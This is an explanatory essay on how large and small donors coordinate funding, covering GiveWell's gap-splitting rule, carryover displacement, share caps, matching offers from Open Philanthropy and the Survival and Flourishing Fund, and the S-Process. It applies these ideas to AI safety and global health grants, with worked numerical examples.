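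Leaving the remaining $30,000 gap unfilled still does less good than filling it, because that money would do 3 units of good at the project but only 1.2 units at B's margin. Karnofsky accepted this kind of loss because he thought filling every gap would eventually drive other donors away. He wrote that most individual donors would probably not notice that their gifts made no difference, but that GiveWell didn't want to offer something that appealed only to people who misunderstood it.

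### The rule Good Ventures used in 2015

GiveWell considered $24.9 million of its top charities' needs too important to risk leaving unfunded, and wanted Good Ventures to cover all of it. It then added up every funding gap that was clearly better than cash transfers and suitable for individual donors, which came to about $89 million. Good Ventures would give the larger of $24.9 million and half of the $89 million, which was about $44.4 million.

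Good Ventures filled the gaps in order of priority until this money ran out. Each dollar from individual donors could still add a full dollar of funding, but to the lower-priority gaps. GiveWell checked that these were still attractive.

Karnofsky chose 50% partly because he didn't want to base the share on a forecast of what individuals would give. If Good Ventures paid 60% because it expected individuals to cover 40%, a generous year from individuals would lower its share the next year, so it would in effect be filling the gap a year late.

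Some readers suggested other approaches. Maxwell Fritz preferred that Good Ventures fully fund the top charities and that GiveWell find new ones for the public, even if the new list was harder to market. Michael Dickens suggested trying different rules in different years. Karnofsky replied that a year or two of donation data wouldn't settle a concern about long-term incentives.

The economist S. Nageeb Ali thought splitting was defensible, according to GiveWell's notes of their 2016 conversation, though he hadn't seen it before and said economists had done little work on it. He liked that the large funder moves first and gives everyone else a definite amount to raise. He and Karnofsky also discussed a compromise in which Good Ventures would pay 50%, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of the remaining gap.

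If B fills half of the remaining gap, each outside dollar adds 50 cents to the project's funding, and a gift is worth 7 units per $100,000. With $20,000 from outside donors, the project gets $85,000. If B instead tops the project up to 80% of its budget, the first $30,000 from outside donors adds nothing and the next $20,000 adds its full amount. In that case, donors can't tell how much their own gift will add unless they know what the others are giving.

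### When an unfilled gap carries over

Karnofsky wrote that splitting would avoid "any reality or appearance" of displacing individuals' donations. Carl Shulman, a researcher who did some consulting for GiveWell, objected in 2016 that this is true only within a single year. If a charity still needs the money a year later, the large funder will count the need again and pay half of it.

Suppose a donor gives $1,000 towards a gap that never expires. The next year's gap is $1,000 smaller, so Good Ventures gives $500 less. That leaves $500 less to fund the year after, so Good Ventures gives $250 less, and then $125 less. The donor's impact falls to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of the gift over the three years.

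If the large funder recalculates more often, splitting becomes almost the same as filling. Shulman imagined a funder that starts with a $1 billion gap and pays half of what remains every day for 31 days. If nobody else gives, less than 50 cents is left at the end.

Real gaps do expire. A charity may miss a malaria season, or an AI safety group may lose the researcher it wanted to hire. Let x be the fraction of the unmet gap that expires each year. If nobody gives the extra dollar, x of that dollar's worth of need expires before the large funder returns. The large funder then pays half of the remaining 1 − x, which leaves (1 − x)/2 at risk for another year, and so on. The donor's dollar prevents all of these losses, which add up to:

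x + x(1 − x)/2 + x(1 − x)²/4 + … = 2x/(1 + x)

The rest of the dollar only replaces money that the large funder would have given later. The last column applies this to the running example and ignores any harm from the delay.

| Share of the unmet gap that expires each year | What a $1 gift adds | Value per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 cents | 5.1 |
| 25% | 40 cents | 6.4 |
| 50% | 67 cents | 8.0 |
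| 100% | $1 | 10 |

Even needs that lapse quickly may last long enough for the large funder to meet them. Suppose a charity has $100 million of new needs each year, each need can wait one year, and the charity pays for the oldest first. A funder that splits the gap gives half of it, or $50 million, in the first year. The other $50 million carries over, so the gap in the second year is $150 million and the funder gives $75 million, which covers everything left from the first year. Its giving then rises towards $100 million a year. The funder eventually meets every need, some of them a year late, so an outside gift makes some work happen sooner but doesn't increase the total amount of work funded.

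This gives donors to AI safety a reason to prefer needs that can't wait, such as a salary for someone with another job offer. A larger computing budget often can wait, so a gift towards it is more likely to reduce the large funder's grant next year. Early money can also increase that grant, because a young group that grows faster may have a larger funding gap the following year.

GiveWell acknowledged in 2014 that a gift to one of its charities might lead Good Ventures to give that charity less the next year. It called the link indirect and rough, because circumstances change, its forecasts were limited and it usually recommended round numbers. But rounding doesn't remove the effect on average, because a small gift usually leaves a rounded grant unchanged but occasionally lowers it by far more than the gift.

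Shulman suggested several remedies:

- The large funder could split only the needs that are new each year, and leave the old ones out of its calculation.
- It could estimate how much displacement carryover causes and offset it, for example with matching.
- It could publish that estimate, so that donors know what their gifts add.
- It could pay for some charities in full and leave the public those that can absorb almost unlimited money, such as GiveDirectly.

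Splitting only new needs protects the outside donor's impact but leaves B with less control over what the project gets. If outside donors don't cover their half, that half stays unfunded until the need expires.

### Hoffman's case against partial funding

Other critics thought Good Ventures shouldn't split the funding gap at all. Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* argued that it should either fund the top charities in full or stop funding them, depending on what else it could do with the money.

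Hoffman's series *GiveWell* distinguishes a "bold" claim from a "mild" one. The bold claim is that Good Ventures has better uses for its money than the top charities. If so, it should stop funding them, or at least cut its grants until the claim is no longer true. The mild claim is that the top charities are better than Good Ventures' other options, but that other donors' alternatives are even worse. Good Ventures should then give no more than it has to, so that other donors keep giving to the top charities.

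The running example shows why the mild claim matters. Suppose outside donors have $50,000. If B splits the project's cost with them, B has $50,000 left for its marginal grant, and the total is 12 units. If B promises to fill the gap and the donors give their $50,000 elsewhere, the total depends on what they fund instead. At 2 units per $100,000, they add 1 unit and the total is 11. At 6 units per $100,000, they add 3 and the total is 13, so B does better by funding the whole project than by splitting it.

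Karnofsky had moved towards the bold claim by the end of 2016, when he guessed that the last dollar Good Ventures would ever give was worth more than a dollar to GiveWell's top charities (Karnofsky 2016, *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*). He illustrated this with four independent possibilities, such as a large need for work on AI risk, each with a 10% chance of making that last dollar five times as good as a dollar to the top charities. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the last dollar were worthless otherwise, it would on average be about 1.7 times as good as a dollar to the top charities.

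This guess implied giving the top charities very little. Karnofsky still recommended $50 million, mainly because he didn't want to cut funding suddenly because of a view that might soon change. Splitting no longer determined the amount, though he kept it as the default for the hardest coordination problems. He also regretted devoting nearly all his time on this question to coordination, when the value of the last dollar mattered more.

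In a 2015 comment that Hoffman quotes, Karnofsky gave another reason not to displace individuals' donations. He said that many donors he had spoken to were uncomfortable with some of Good Ventures' more debatable grants. These donors had chosen charities with concrete, checkable results, and under a filling rule they would in effect pay for those grants instead. This objection holds even if Good Ventures is right about the value of its grants.

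Hoffman thought GiveWell was too quick to assume that other donors would withdraw. He compared their relationship to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Good Ventures could begin by cooperating, funding the top charities and trusting other donors to use their own money well. It could survey those donors and become more guarded if they did stop giving.

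A commenter replied that cooperation doesn't require one side to pay for everything. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, where each funder's next-best project is worth 4 units to that funder alone, A gets 14 units and B gets 10 if B pays for the whole first project. If each pays half and puts its other $50,000 into its own next-best project, both get 12, and the combined total is still 24.

Hoffman agreed, but thought donors could get most of this benefit without a fixed split. They could tell each other what they had given, and Good Ventures could fund part of the gap, wait for other gifts, and then fill the rest. It could also subtract any excess from the next year's gap. Subtracting the excess would work for the charity, but it is the same delayed displacement that Shulman objected to.

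If Good Ventures did split the gap, Hoffman thought its fair share was well above 80%. Good Ventures could give about $500 million a year, or 5% of a $10 billion fortune, while other donors gave about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015. If each side paid in proportion to these amounts, Good Ventures would pay 93%. But that is too high for a split based on budgets, because it compares Good Ventures' whole annual budget with only the part of other donors' charitable budgets that went through GiveWell. Hoffman suggested surveying those donors to find a better number.

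A higher share would also increase displacement through carryover. If a quarter of the unmet gap expires each year, an outside dollar adds 40 cents when the large funder pays half of what remains and 29 cents when it pays 80%.

Hoffman also worried about honesty. Partial funding suggested to the public that Good Ventures considered the top charities among the best uses of its money and that money for them was scarce. He doubted that both were true, and proposed offering refunds to donors who felt misled. GiveWell had published its reasoning, but donors who hadn't read it could easily have got that impression.

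He thought the greatest damage was to attention rather than money. He knew of several people who had been reluctant to investigate a giving opportunity because they didn't want to interfere with Open Philanthropy. He proposed that Open Philanthropy list what it was investigating, what it had abandoned, and what it had rejected because money wasn't the constraint.

### When funders disagree about how much a grantee should get

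So far B and the outside donors have agreed on the size of the gap, but funders and donors can disagree. In 2014, GiveWell thought SCI, the deworming charity, should raise at most $6.3 million. A donor who had told GiveWell about a planned $1 million gift would have preferred $8.3 million.

If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its target, it would have recommended that other donors give $1 million less, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given after everyone else, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two, and the donor agreed. The donor's $1 million therefore added $500,000 to SCI's funding and freed $500,000 of other donors' money.

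GiveWell worried that using the information in full would punish the donor for sharing it, but ignoring it seemed unfair to everyone else who relied on its targets. Fritz accepted the compromise but disliked that GiveWell had changed a published target because one donor disagreed with it.

Another reader, David Barry, averaged the two preferred targets, weighting each by how much money stood behind it. GiveWell was trying to move $3.3 million to SCI, which gave a target of about $6.77 million. But Barry noticed that if the donor had asked for $25 million, the same $1 million gift would have raised the target by $4.35 million. GiveWell's midpoint avoids this because it depends on the size of the donor's gift, not on how much the donor asks for. Barry came to prefer a version that also used only what the donor could pay for, which gave a target of about $6.5 million.

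Oliver Habryka described a simpler rule in a 2024 discussion under a post by Open Philanthropy. He had used it when recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and for another programme, Lightspeed Grants. If one funder wants a group to have A dollars in total, another wants it to have B, and they have similar budgets, each pays half of its own preferred amount:

A/2 + B/2

Suppose funder A thinks a research group should have $100,000 and funder B thinks it should have $200,000. If each pays half of its own target, A gives $50,000, B gives $100,000, and the group gets $150,000. Without this rule, A might pay $100,000 first and B might add another $100,000 to reach its target. Habryka thought A could then reasonably take back half of its grant. That would bring the total to the same $150,000, so the order in which the funders act would no longer matter.

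The halfway rule divides the cost but doesn't prevent displacement. If both funders want the group to have $200,000, each pays $100,000, and each grant frees $100,000 of the other's money. If A wants the group to have only $100,000 and B would otherwise have paid $200,000 alone, the group gets $50,000 less when A joins in. A grantee that knows this has a reason not to apply to A, or not to tell B that it applied.

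The rule also works badly when one funder is much smaller than the other. In the SCI case, it would have required the donor to pay half of $8.3 million, about four times the planned gift.

### The $200,000 dispute

Habryka described his rule in response to a complaint about Open Philanthropy. A commenter said they had heard that Open Philanthropy promised an AI safety project a grant, then cut it by exactly the amount SFF had since promised. The commenter soon corrected the story and apologised, because the events had happened in a different order and Open Philanthropy had broken no promise.

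The commenter then posted an account from someone involved, who wanted to stay anonymous. The group had applied to Open Philanthropy and was in active discussions with it in late 2022 or early 2023 when the group received $200,000 through SFF's speculation grants, which are quick grants outside the fund's main round. Open Philanthropy then confirmed that it would fund the lower of the group's budget scenarios, minus the $200,000.

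The grantee could roughly understand why Open Philanthropy didn't want to pay the full amount, but objected that it had let SFF's money replace its own dollar for dollar without talking to SFF. This left Open Philanthropy with $200,000 more for its other priorities, while SFF got no extra money for its own.

The grantee also regretted not telling Open Philanthropy clearly that part of SFF's money was unrestricted. The grantee could have spent that part outside the programme Open Philanthropy was funding, so the money didn't necessarily reduce the programme's funding gap.

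An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that once a funder has agreed to fund something, it is "not good to fully funge" against other grantmakers' money. The employee couldn't identify the project and wanted more context before judging the case. In the corrected story, Open Philanthropy hadn't yet agreed to anything, so this principle doesn't clearly cover what happened.

Neel Nanda, an AI interpretability researcher, defended such reductions with his own case. After an FTX grant fell through, he needed money for his salary over a fixed period, and more money wouldn't have made him work longer. Another funder gave him part of it and Open Philanthropy paid the rest, which he found "extremely reasonable". The commenter who had raised the complaint agreed that this was reasonable.

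Nanda also pointed out that some projects get worse with too much money. Open Philanthropy might think a group works well on $100,000 but would expand too fast on $200,000. If it grants $100,000 and SFF then adds another $100,000, the first grant does harm by Open Philanthropy's own standards.

This defence is weaker for a group that can use more money. The anonymous group had at least one larger budget scenario, so it presumably had plans for extra funds. Open Philanthropy may have thought those plans fell below its funding bar, but SFF might have valued them more. If the lower budget had been $600,000, the group would have got $600,000 with or without SFF. If Open Philanthropy had instead cut its grant by only half of SFF's contribution, the group would have got $700,000.

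Nanda acknowledged the bad incentives. Grantees may hide other funding, and other funders may avoid anything Open Philanthropy is likely to support. He thought a partial reduction, as Habryka had suggested, was probably better than a full one. He also mentioned that a funder could offer the whole amount at once but say it will drop to half if another funder joins. That way, the grantee doesn't have to wait for other decisions, and everyone knows about the reduction before they give.

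### What Coefficient Giving has said since

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) doesn't appear to have published a rule on when it will cut an AI safety grant because another funder has given. But in a call for AI governance proposals, it asks applicants for permission to share their materials with other funders, and says that more than 20 philanthropists are interested in its recommendations. Funders can then talk before either commits money, which is the step the anonymous grantee thought was missing.

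Coefficient Giving has been more explicit about global health. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that it tries to fund GiveWell up to the point where both organisations' marginal grants do about equally well. GiveWell raised $307 million from other sources in 2024, compared with a median forecast of $421 million. With less money, GiveWell has to leave better programmes unfunded, so Coefficient Giving has more reason to support it. The shortfall mattered less to the decision than a change in how Coefficient Giving compared the two organisations' estimates, but responding to it is a mild form of filling the gap.

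Displacement can also work in the other direction. If other donors give GiveWell more, its marginal grants get weaker, and Coefficient Giving has a reason to put more of its own money elsewhere. But if the marginal grants are equally good, this displacement loses no value, because v and w are the same. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving told donors that its larger commitment to GiveWell shouldn't affect their choice between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving's own global health work.

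Coefficient Giving estimated, however, that its own bar was about 4.5 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's was 6 times. If a marginal gift to GiveWell led Coefficient Giving to move the same amount of money to its own marginal grants, the gift would lose a quarter of its value, compared with 60% under full displacement in the running example.

Coefficient Giving also said that it was "perfectly rational" for donors to redirect some of their giving as GiveWell's marginal grants got weaker, though it warned them not to overreact. GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it gets enough funding that it thinks they have more effective options. AI safety donors would find a similar promise useful, but to make one, a funder would need a way to compare its marginal grants with what those donors could fund elsewhere.

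## Caps on one funder's share of a budget, and matching offers

A share cap limits how much of a grantee's money can come from one funder. Suppose B will provide at most a share s of a group's income. If B gives F and everyone else gives O, then:

F ≤ s(F + O), so F ≤ O × s/(1 − s)

Each outside dollar therefore allows B to give another s/(1 − s) dollars. That is $0.50 with a cap of one third, $1 with a cap of one half, $2 with a cap of two thirds and $19 with a cap of 95%.

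B gives this extra money only if it wanted to give more than the cap allowed. The table shows a safety group with a $1 million budget and a funder B that would fill any gap but has a cap of one half on its share of the budget.

| Others give | B gives | Group's total | Effect of the next outside $1 on B's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $1 more |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1 more |
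| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | $1 less |
| $700,000 | $300,000 | $1 million | $1 less |

Suppose each $100,000 does 10 units of good at the group and 4 at B's marginal grant. Until others have given $500,000, an outside $100,000 is worth 16 units, because B adds another $100,000. After that it is worth 4, because B cuts its grant by $100,000. With a cap of two thirds, the drop comes once others have given about $333,000.

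The cap has no effect if B wants to give less than it allows. If B thinks $200,000 is the right grant and others give $400,000, B gives $200,000 with or without the cap, and each additional dollar from others adds a dollar to the budget.

B could also apply its cap to the planned budget instead of the group's actual income. It would then give $500,000 however little others gave. This is the splitting rule, and an outside gift wouldn't lead B to give more.

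Caps can also make funders wait for each other. If A and B are a group's only funders and each will pay at most half of its budget, neither can give more than the other, and neither can go first. If each will pay at most a third, they can't fund the group at all without another funder.

### Whose limit it is, and what it is for

Holden Karnofsky told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had no rule against paying more than half of an organisation's budget, although people have sometimes described it as refusing to do so. He said it was nervous about providing too large a share of a group's funding, but it paid more than half at many organisations in the effective altruism community, and sometimes 95%.

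Open Philanthropy sometimes calculated a fair share. It estimated how much money from all funders could plausibly go to a group, and paid in proportion to its own part of that money, which was often about two thirds. If two thirds had been a strict cap, each extra dollar from outside donors would have brought another $2 from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought it actually brought less than $1. The lower figure makes sense if Open Philanthropy often paid more than its fair share when other donors fell short.

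The roughly one-for-one leverage that Coefficient Giving described in 2025 comes from limits that grantees set on Good Ventures' share of their budgets. This implicit match exists only if a grantee would turn down Good Ventures' money to stay within its limit. A grantee about to miss payroll might relax the limit instead. A donor can ask whether the grantee has ever refused or postponed a grant because of it. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

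These limits are partly meant to keep grantees independent. Karnofsky worried that a group with a single funder would be afraid to upset it and would have no other relationships to fall back on. Such a group also answers to only a few people. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, several managers at EA Funds thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. So dependence can change a grantee's decisions even when the funder doesn't ask for anything.

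Caps can also help a group survive the loss of its main funder. If a group has six months of spending in reserve and its only funder leaves, it can last six months. If that funder was paying half and the other donors stay, it can last a year. But a strict cap makes the group more vulnerable to losing the other donors. If the cap is 50% and the main funder is giving the maximum, it has to cut its grant by $100,000 when another donor withdraws $100,000.

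The other reasons for caps are credibility in policy work and a check on one funder's judgement. Both depend on who provides the rest of the money. A right-of-centre policy group gains little credibility if the other half of its budget comes from donors who resemble Good Ventures. Outside donors don't check B's judgement if they give to whatever B recommends.

### The US public support test

US tax law also encourages charities to have several sources of money. A charity that relies on donations usually has to pass a public support test to count as a public charity. If it fails and doesn't qualify in some other way, it becomes a private foundation, which must follow stricter rules.

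The main test, described in instructions from the US tax authority (the IRS), requires at least a third of the charity's support over five years to come from the general public, governments and other public charities. Each donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support, although money from governments and publicly supported charities counts in full.

Suppose a safety group receives $5 million over five years, including $3 million from a private foundation. Only $100,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support. If the other $2 million comes from small donors, public support is $2.1 million, or 42%, and the group passes the one-third test. If the $2 million comes instead from ten donors who give $200,000 each, only half of each gift counts. Public support is then $1.1 million, or 22%, and the group fails.

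If everyone else's money counts in full, one private funder can provide up to about 69% of the total, so the test works much like a cap of two thirds. When a group is at the limit, each additional $1 in small outside gifts lets that funder give about $2.20 more.

Several exceptions make the test less strict:

- A charity with between 10% and a third of public support can still qualify if its circumstances show that it is publicly supported. The IRS looks at whether it regularly raises money from the public and whether its board represents broad public interests, among other things. One private funder could then provide up to 92%.
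- A new charity doesn't have to meet the test in its first five years.
- A charity can leave out a large and unexpected gift that would endanger its status, under certain conditions.
- A second test, which the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* summarises, also counts income from activities related to the charity's purpose. This could help a group that charges for training courses.

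The law doesn't stop a funder from making a grant, and many young safety groups can ignore the public support test for years. But if a group says it needs small donors to protect its public charity status, a donor can check by asking for its public support percentage, which the group has to calculate for its tax return from its sixth year.

### When a match is real

A matching offer is closely related to a cap. If B gives k dollars for every outside dollar, it provides k/(1 + k) of the combined money. A 2-to-1 match therefore gives B the same share as a cap of two thirds, as long as the match lasts.

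The value of a match depends on what B would have done with the money if nobody had claimed it. Let q be the value of a dollar in that alternative use, as a fraction of its value at the grantee. An outside donor's $1 brings in k dollars from B, so the grantee gains 1 + k dollars. B's alternative loses k dollars, which would have done as much good as kq dollars at the grantee. The match therefore multiplies the value of the gift by:

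1 + k(1 − q)

This is the general formula for leverage with r = k and everything measured in dollars at the grantee.

| Match | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25-to-1 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 1-to-1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2-to-1 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 4-to-1 | 5 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1 |

A 2-to-1 match triples the value of a gift, as is usually claimed, only if q is zero, meaning B's money would otherwise have done no good. In the running example q is 0.4, so the match roughly doubles the gift's value. If B would have given the unclaimed money to the same grantee anyway, q is 1 and the match adds nothing. If B's alternative is better than the grantee, the match reduces the gift's value, and a 2-to-1 match reduces it to zero when q reaches 1.5.

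A donor may not know which of these is true. If there is a 50% chance that B would pay the grantee anyway and a 50% chance that it would fund its marginal grant instead, q averages 0.7 in the running example, so the 2-to-1 match multiplies the gift by 1.6.

Most matches also have a limit, so if other donors will claim all the matching money before the deadline, one more gift doesn't bring in any more. If there is only a 25% chance that some of the match would otherwise go unclaimed, the running example's multiplier falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

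### The Long-Term Future Fund's match in 2023

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has since closed, $2 for every $1 it raised over six months. Open Philanthropy capped its match at $3.5 million, so the offer covered the first $1.75 million of outside gifts. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community, received the same offer.

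Open Philanthropy did not match gifts from donors who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds together, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained that matching these gifts might make the funds more dependent on existing major donors.

In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a fundraising page on the grant site Manifund, the fund manager Linch Zhang told a donor who had called the match too good a deal to miss that people needed to be careful. Zhang was reasonably confident that the LTFF would not get the matching money without public donations. But that money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for protecting the long-term future, so a match that seemed to triple a gift was worth less to donors the more they liked Open Philanthropy's other grants in that area. Zabel said much the same in *EA Funds organisational update*.

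A donor who thought those other grants were 90% as good as the LTFF's should have valued a $1,000 gift as much as $1,200 of LTFF spending, or $2,800 if they thought the other grants were only 10% as good. If the LTFF's managers were right that their AI safety grants were about as good as Open Philanthropy's, the match barely changed the value of a gift to that work.

The match doesn't establish that q was low. Open Philanthropy may have offered it because it preferred the LTFF to its own alternatives, which would suggest a low q, but it was also trying to make the LTFF less dependent on its money. Zabel warned that donors shouldn't necessarily take the offer as a strong endorsement.

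The LTFF claimed the full $3.5 million by about the end of December 2023, roughly a month before the deadline. In hindsight, a small gift in the autumn probably only made the matching money run out slightly sooner. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then and didn't expect to claim the rest. Each dollar given there still drew in $2 of matching money, although that doesn't show which fund made better grants.

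While it lasted, the match made the LTFF more dependent on Open Philanthropy. The LTFF aimed to raise $6.2 million in six months, including the $3.5 million match, so Open Philanthropy would have provided 56% of its money, compared with 40% in 2022. Open Philanthropy planned for this to be temporary and said any later match might have a lower rate.

The match was more useful as a way to divide the cost, because other donors knew in advance that Open Philanthropy would pay two thirds of the matched amount. Some donors might be happy to pay a third of a fund's costs, but only if they know someone else will cover the rest.

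### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in its 2025 round, and they continue in 2026. Under SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, each applicant proposes a matching rate between $0.25 and $4 for every outside dollar, an amount to raise and a deadline. It can ask for part of the money as an ordinary grant first, and it can exclude particular donors from the match. A group that raises only part of its target still gets part of the pledge, as long as it can claim at least $10,000 for the quarter. The pledges aren't legally binding.

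Applicants to SFF have a reason to ask for a match instead of an ordinary grant, because a match can raise their priority for funding. SFF's software first calculates what each group would receive without matching. It then estimates how much more good the grant would do with the outside money the match should bring in, and raises the group's priority by that ratio. A lower matching rate usually means a bigger boost, because the group has to raise more outside money for each dollar pledged.

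Suppose a group does 10 units of good per $100,000. A funder pledges to match outside gifts 1-to-1, up to $100,000, and the group raises the full $100,000. The total is 20 units, twice what the pledge money does alone, so the ratio is 2. But if the outside donors would otherwise have funded a project worth 4 units, the pledge and the gifts add only 16, and the ratio should be 1.6. If those donors would have given to the group anyway, the ratio should be 1.

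SFF counts gifts toward the match even if donors promised them before the pledge, provided the money arrives afterwards, or have never heard of the match. SFF therefore doesn't have to judge each donor's motives, but a group can claim its whole pledge without attracting any extra money. In its outline of the calculation, SFF doesn't mention a deduction for this, though it does say that the software takes other factors into account.

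In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 29 matching pledges worth $8.83 million. Another $0.88 million of earlier quick grants depended on matching. Together, the pledges and these grants made up 28% of the round. Most groups chose a 1-to-1 match, but four chose 0.25-to-1: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), FAR AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project.

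To claim all 29 pledges in full, the groups would have to raise about $15.4 million, including $9.1 million by those four. GovAI, for example, needed about $2.8 million from others to claim $696,000. Grants from large foundations count, so an established group could claim much of a pledge like this with money it already expected. A 0.25-to-1 match is also worth very little to an outside donor, because it can raise the value of a gift by at most a quarter, unless Tallinn would otherwise use the matching money in a way that does harm.

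The largest matching pledge, $1.6 million, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors in its first fundraiser for six years and claimed the full match. About 195 of the donors were new, and they gave 38% of the money. MIRI received $1.29 million of the total on or after 25 December, including $582,000 on the last day.

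The rush fits MIRI's account of donors rallying to secure the match before the 31 December deadline. But many people in the US give at the end of the year for tax reasons, so some of the money would probably have come without a match. MIRI also raised about $200,000 more than it needed to claim the full pledge, so it could have lost any single gift smaller than that and still received all the matching money. Donors couldn't be sure of this at the time, and MIRI's first count in January came to only just over $1.6 million.

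A donor then offered MIRI $2.9 million in January to complete its $6 million goal. If that donor was filling the remaining gap, a smaller total in December would have led to a larger gift in January. The December gifts and SFF's match would then have left the January donor with more money for other uses. Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million soon afterwards, which makes it even harder to say how much MIRI would have lost in the long run if it had missed the match.

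The terms don't cover what Tallinn does with unclaimed money. He might put it into the next round, where the same group could apply again. If a failed fundraiser makes SFF more willing to give that group an ordinary grant, q is close to 1. If the money goes to the best project that SFF would otherwise have left out, q could still be high, because SFF's recommenders may have liked that project nearly as much as the group's. Donors can ask SFF about this before giving.

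The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September, and these can again include matching pledges. All the deadlines for the 2025 pledges have passed, so SFF should be able to publish how much each group claimed, which would show who met their targets. To find out whether the pledges attracted new money, SFF could compare those groups with similar applicants that received ordinary grants.

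### Whether caps leave good work unfunded

A cap can leave a group short of money even when a funder that likes its work has plenty. In the $1 million example, outside donors give $300,000. Without a cap, B gives the other $700,000 and the group does 100 units of good. With a cap of one half, B can give only $300,000 and the group does 60 units. B puts the remaining $400,000 into its marginal grants, which do 16 units, so the total is 24 units lower than without the cap.

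It could make up for this by encouraging other donors to give more. But outside donors would have to raise their giving from $300,000 to $450,000 to bring the total back to 100 units, even if their extra money would otherwise have done no good. If that money would otherwise have done some good, they would have to give more than $450,000.

*EA Funds organisational update* predicted that EA Funds would spend a much larger share of its time on fundraising after Open Philanthropy's fixed grant ended. It also predicted that, even with the match, the LTFF would turn down projects that other funders would have considered good enough.

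Other donors don't always fill funding gaps, even for projects that look good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists additional amounts other donors could give to groups from the round, some with matching pledges.

A cap may still be worthwhile if, without it, the group would be likely to collapse when B left. If collapse would destroy 200 units of future work, the cap would have to reduce the chance of collapse by 12 percentage points to make up for the 24 units lost now. That's plausible for a group that depends entirely on a funder with changing priorities, as Good Ventures' 2024 exit showed. It's less plausible for a group with several years of reserves, or one that B has promised to support for a fixed period and warn well before leaving.

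The case for a cap is strongest when B's money makes the group less effective. Suppose lawmakers dismiss a policy group as B's mouthpiece if more than half of its budget comes from B, and the group then does 7 units of good per $100,000 instead of 10. Without a cap, its full budget of $1 million would do 70 units. With the cap, the group does 60 units and B's other grants do 16, for a total of 76. The grantee usually knows more than the funder about how its audience reacts, which is a reason to let the grantee set this kind of limit.

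For a technical research group, a softer approach than a strict cap will often work better. Under a strict cap, a new group with no other donors would get nothing, and without a first grant it can hardly build a record that attracts other donors. B can instead pay for the core team in full and match outside gifts only for expansion, much as SFF lets applicants ask for an ordinary grant before the match begins. B can also start by funding a large share of the budget and reduce that share over several years.

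## Allocating several funders' money together

Funders can avoid waiting for each other by entering their preferences into one shared calculation that sets how much each of them pays. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a procedure called the S-Process to do this. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, offers a version of the S-Process to any large donor.

Habryka developed the S-Process with Andrew Critch and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for "simulation", because participants can rerun the calculation whenever someone changes their mind.

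### How the S-Process works

1. Each recommender, or grant evaluator, draws a curve for each applicant. It shows how much good the first dollar would do, how that value falls as the applicant gets more, and when another dollar would do no good.
2. Each funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much money to entrust to that person's judgement.
3. Software allocates the money in small steps, such as $1,000. Each step goes through the recommender the funder currently values most, to the applicant that recommender currently values most. The software then updates the curves.
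4. The recommenders discuss the draft results and revise their curves until the last meeting. Funders can then adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a recommender has $150,000 to allocate between two research groups. The first dollar to one group is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. For the second group, the value starts at 6 and falls in a straight line to zero at $300,000. The recommender gives the first $80,000 to the first group, because its next dollar is worth more than 6 until then. The recommender then divides the remaining $70,000 so that the next dollar is worth the same at both groups. The first group ends up with $100,000 and the second with $50,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 5.

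If a second recommender puts $80,000 into the first group, the first recommender gives that group about $43,000 and moves the other $57,000 to the second group. Displacement is about 71%, but the freed money goes directly to the next-best use.

An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) needs only one enthusiastic recommender. In 2025, $1.56 million of the $1.61 million recommended for MIRI came from the three recommenders in SFF's Freedom Track, which focuses on AI and concentrated power, and $46,000 came from the six in the Main Track. To give some weight to broad support, SFF also used a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. The simulated recommender allocated about 10% of the money that year, including $676,000 of FAR AI's $919,000.

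The S-Process doesn't necessarily divide a shared project's cost evenly between funders. In a 2023 round funded by Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended that The Future Society, a policy group, receive $365,000 from the institute and $11,000 from Tallinn.

### Money an applicant already has

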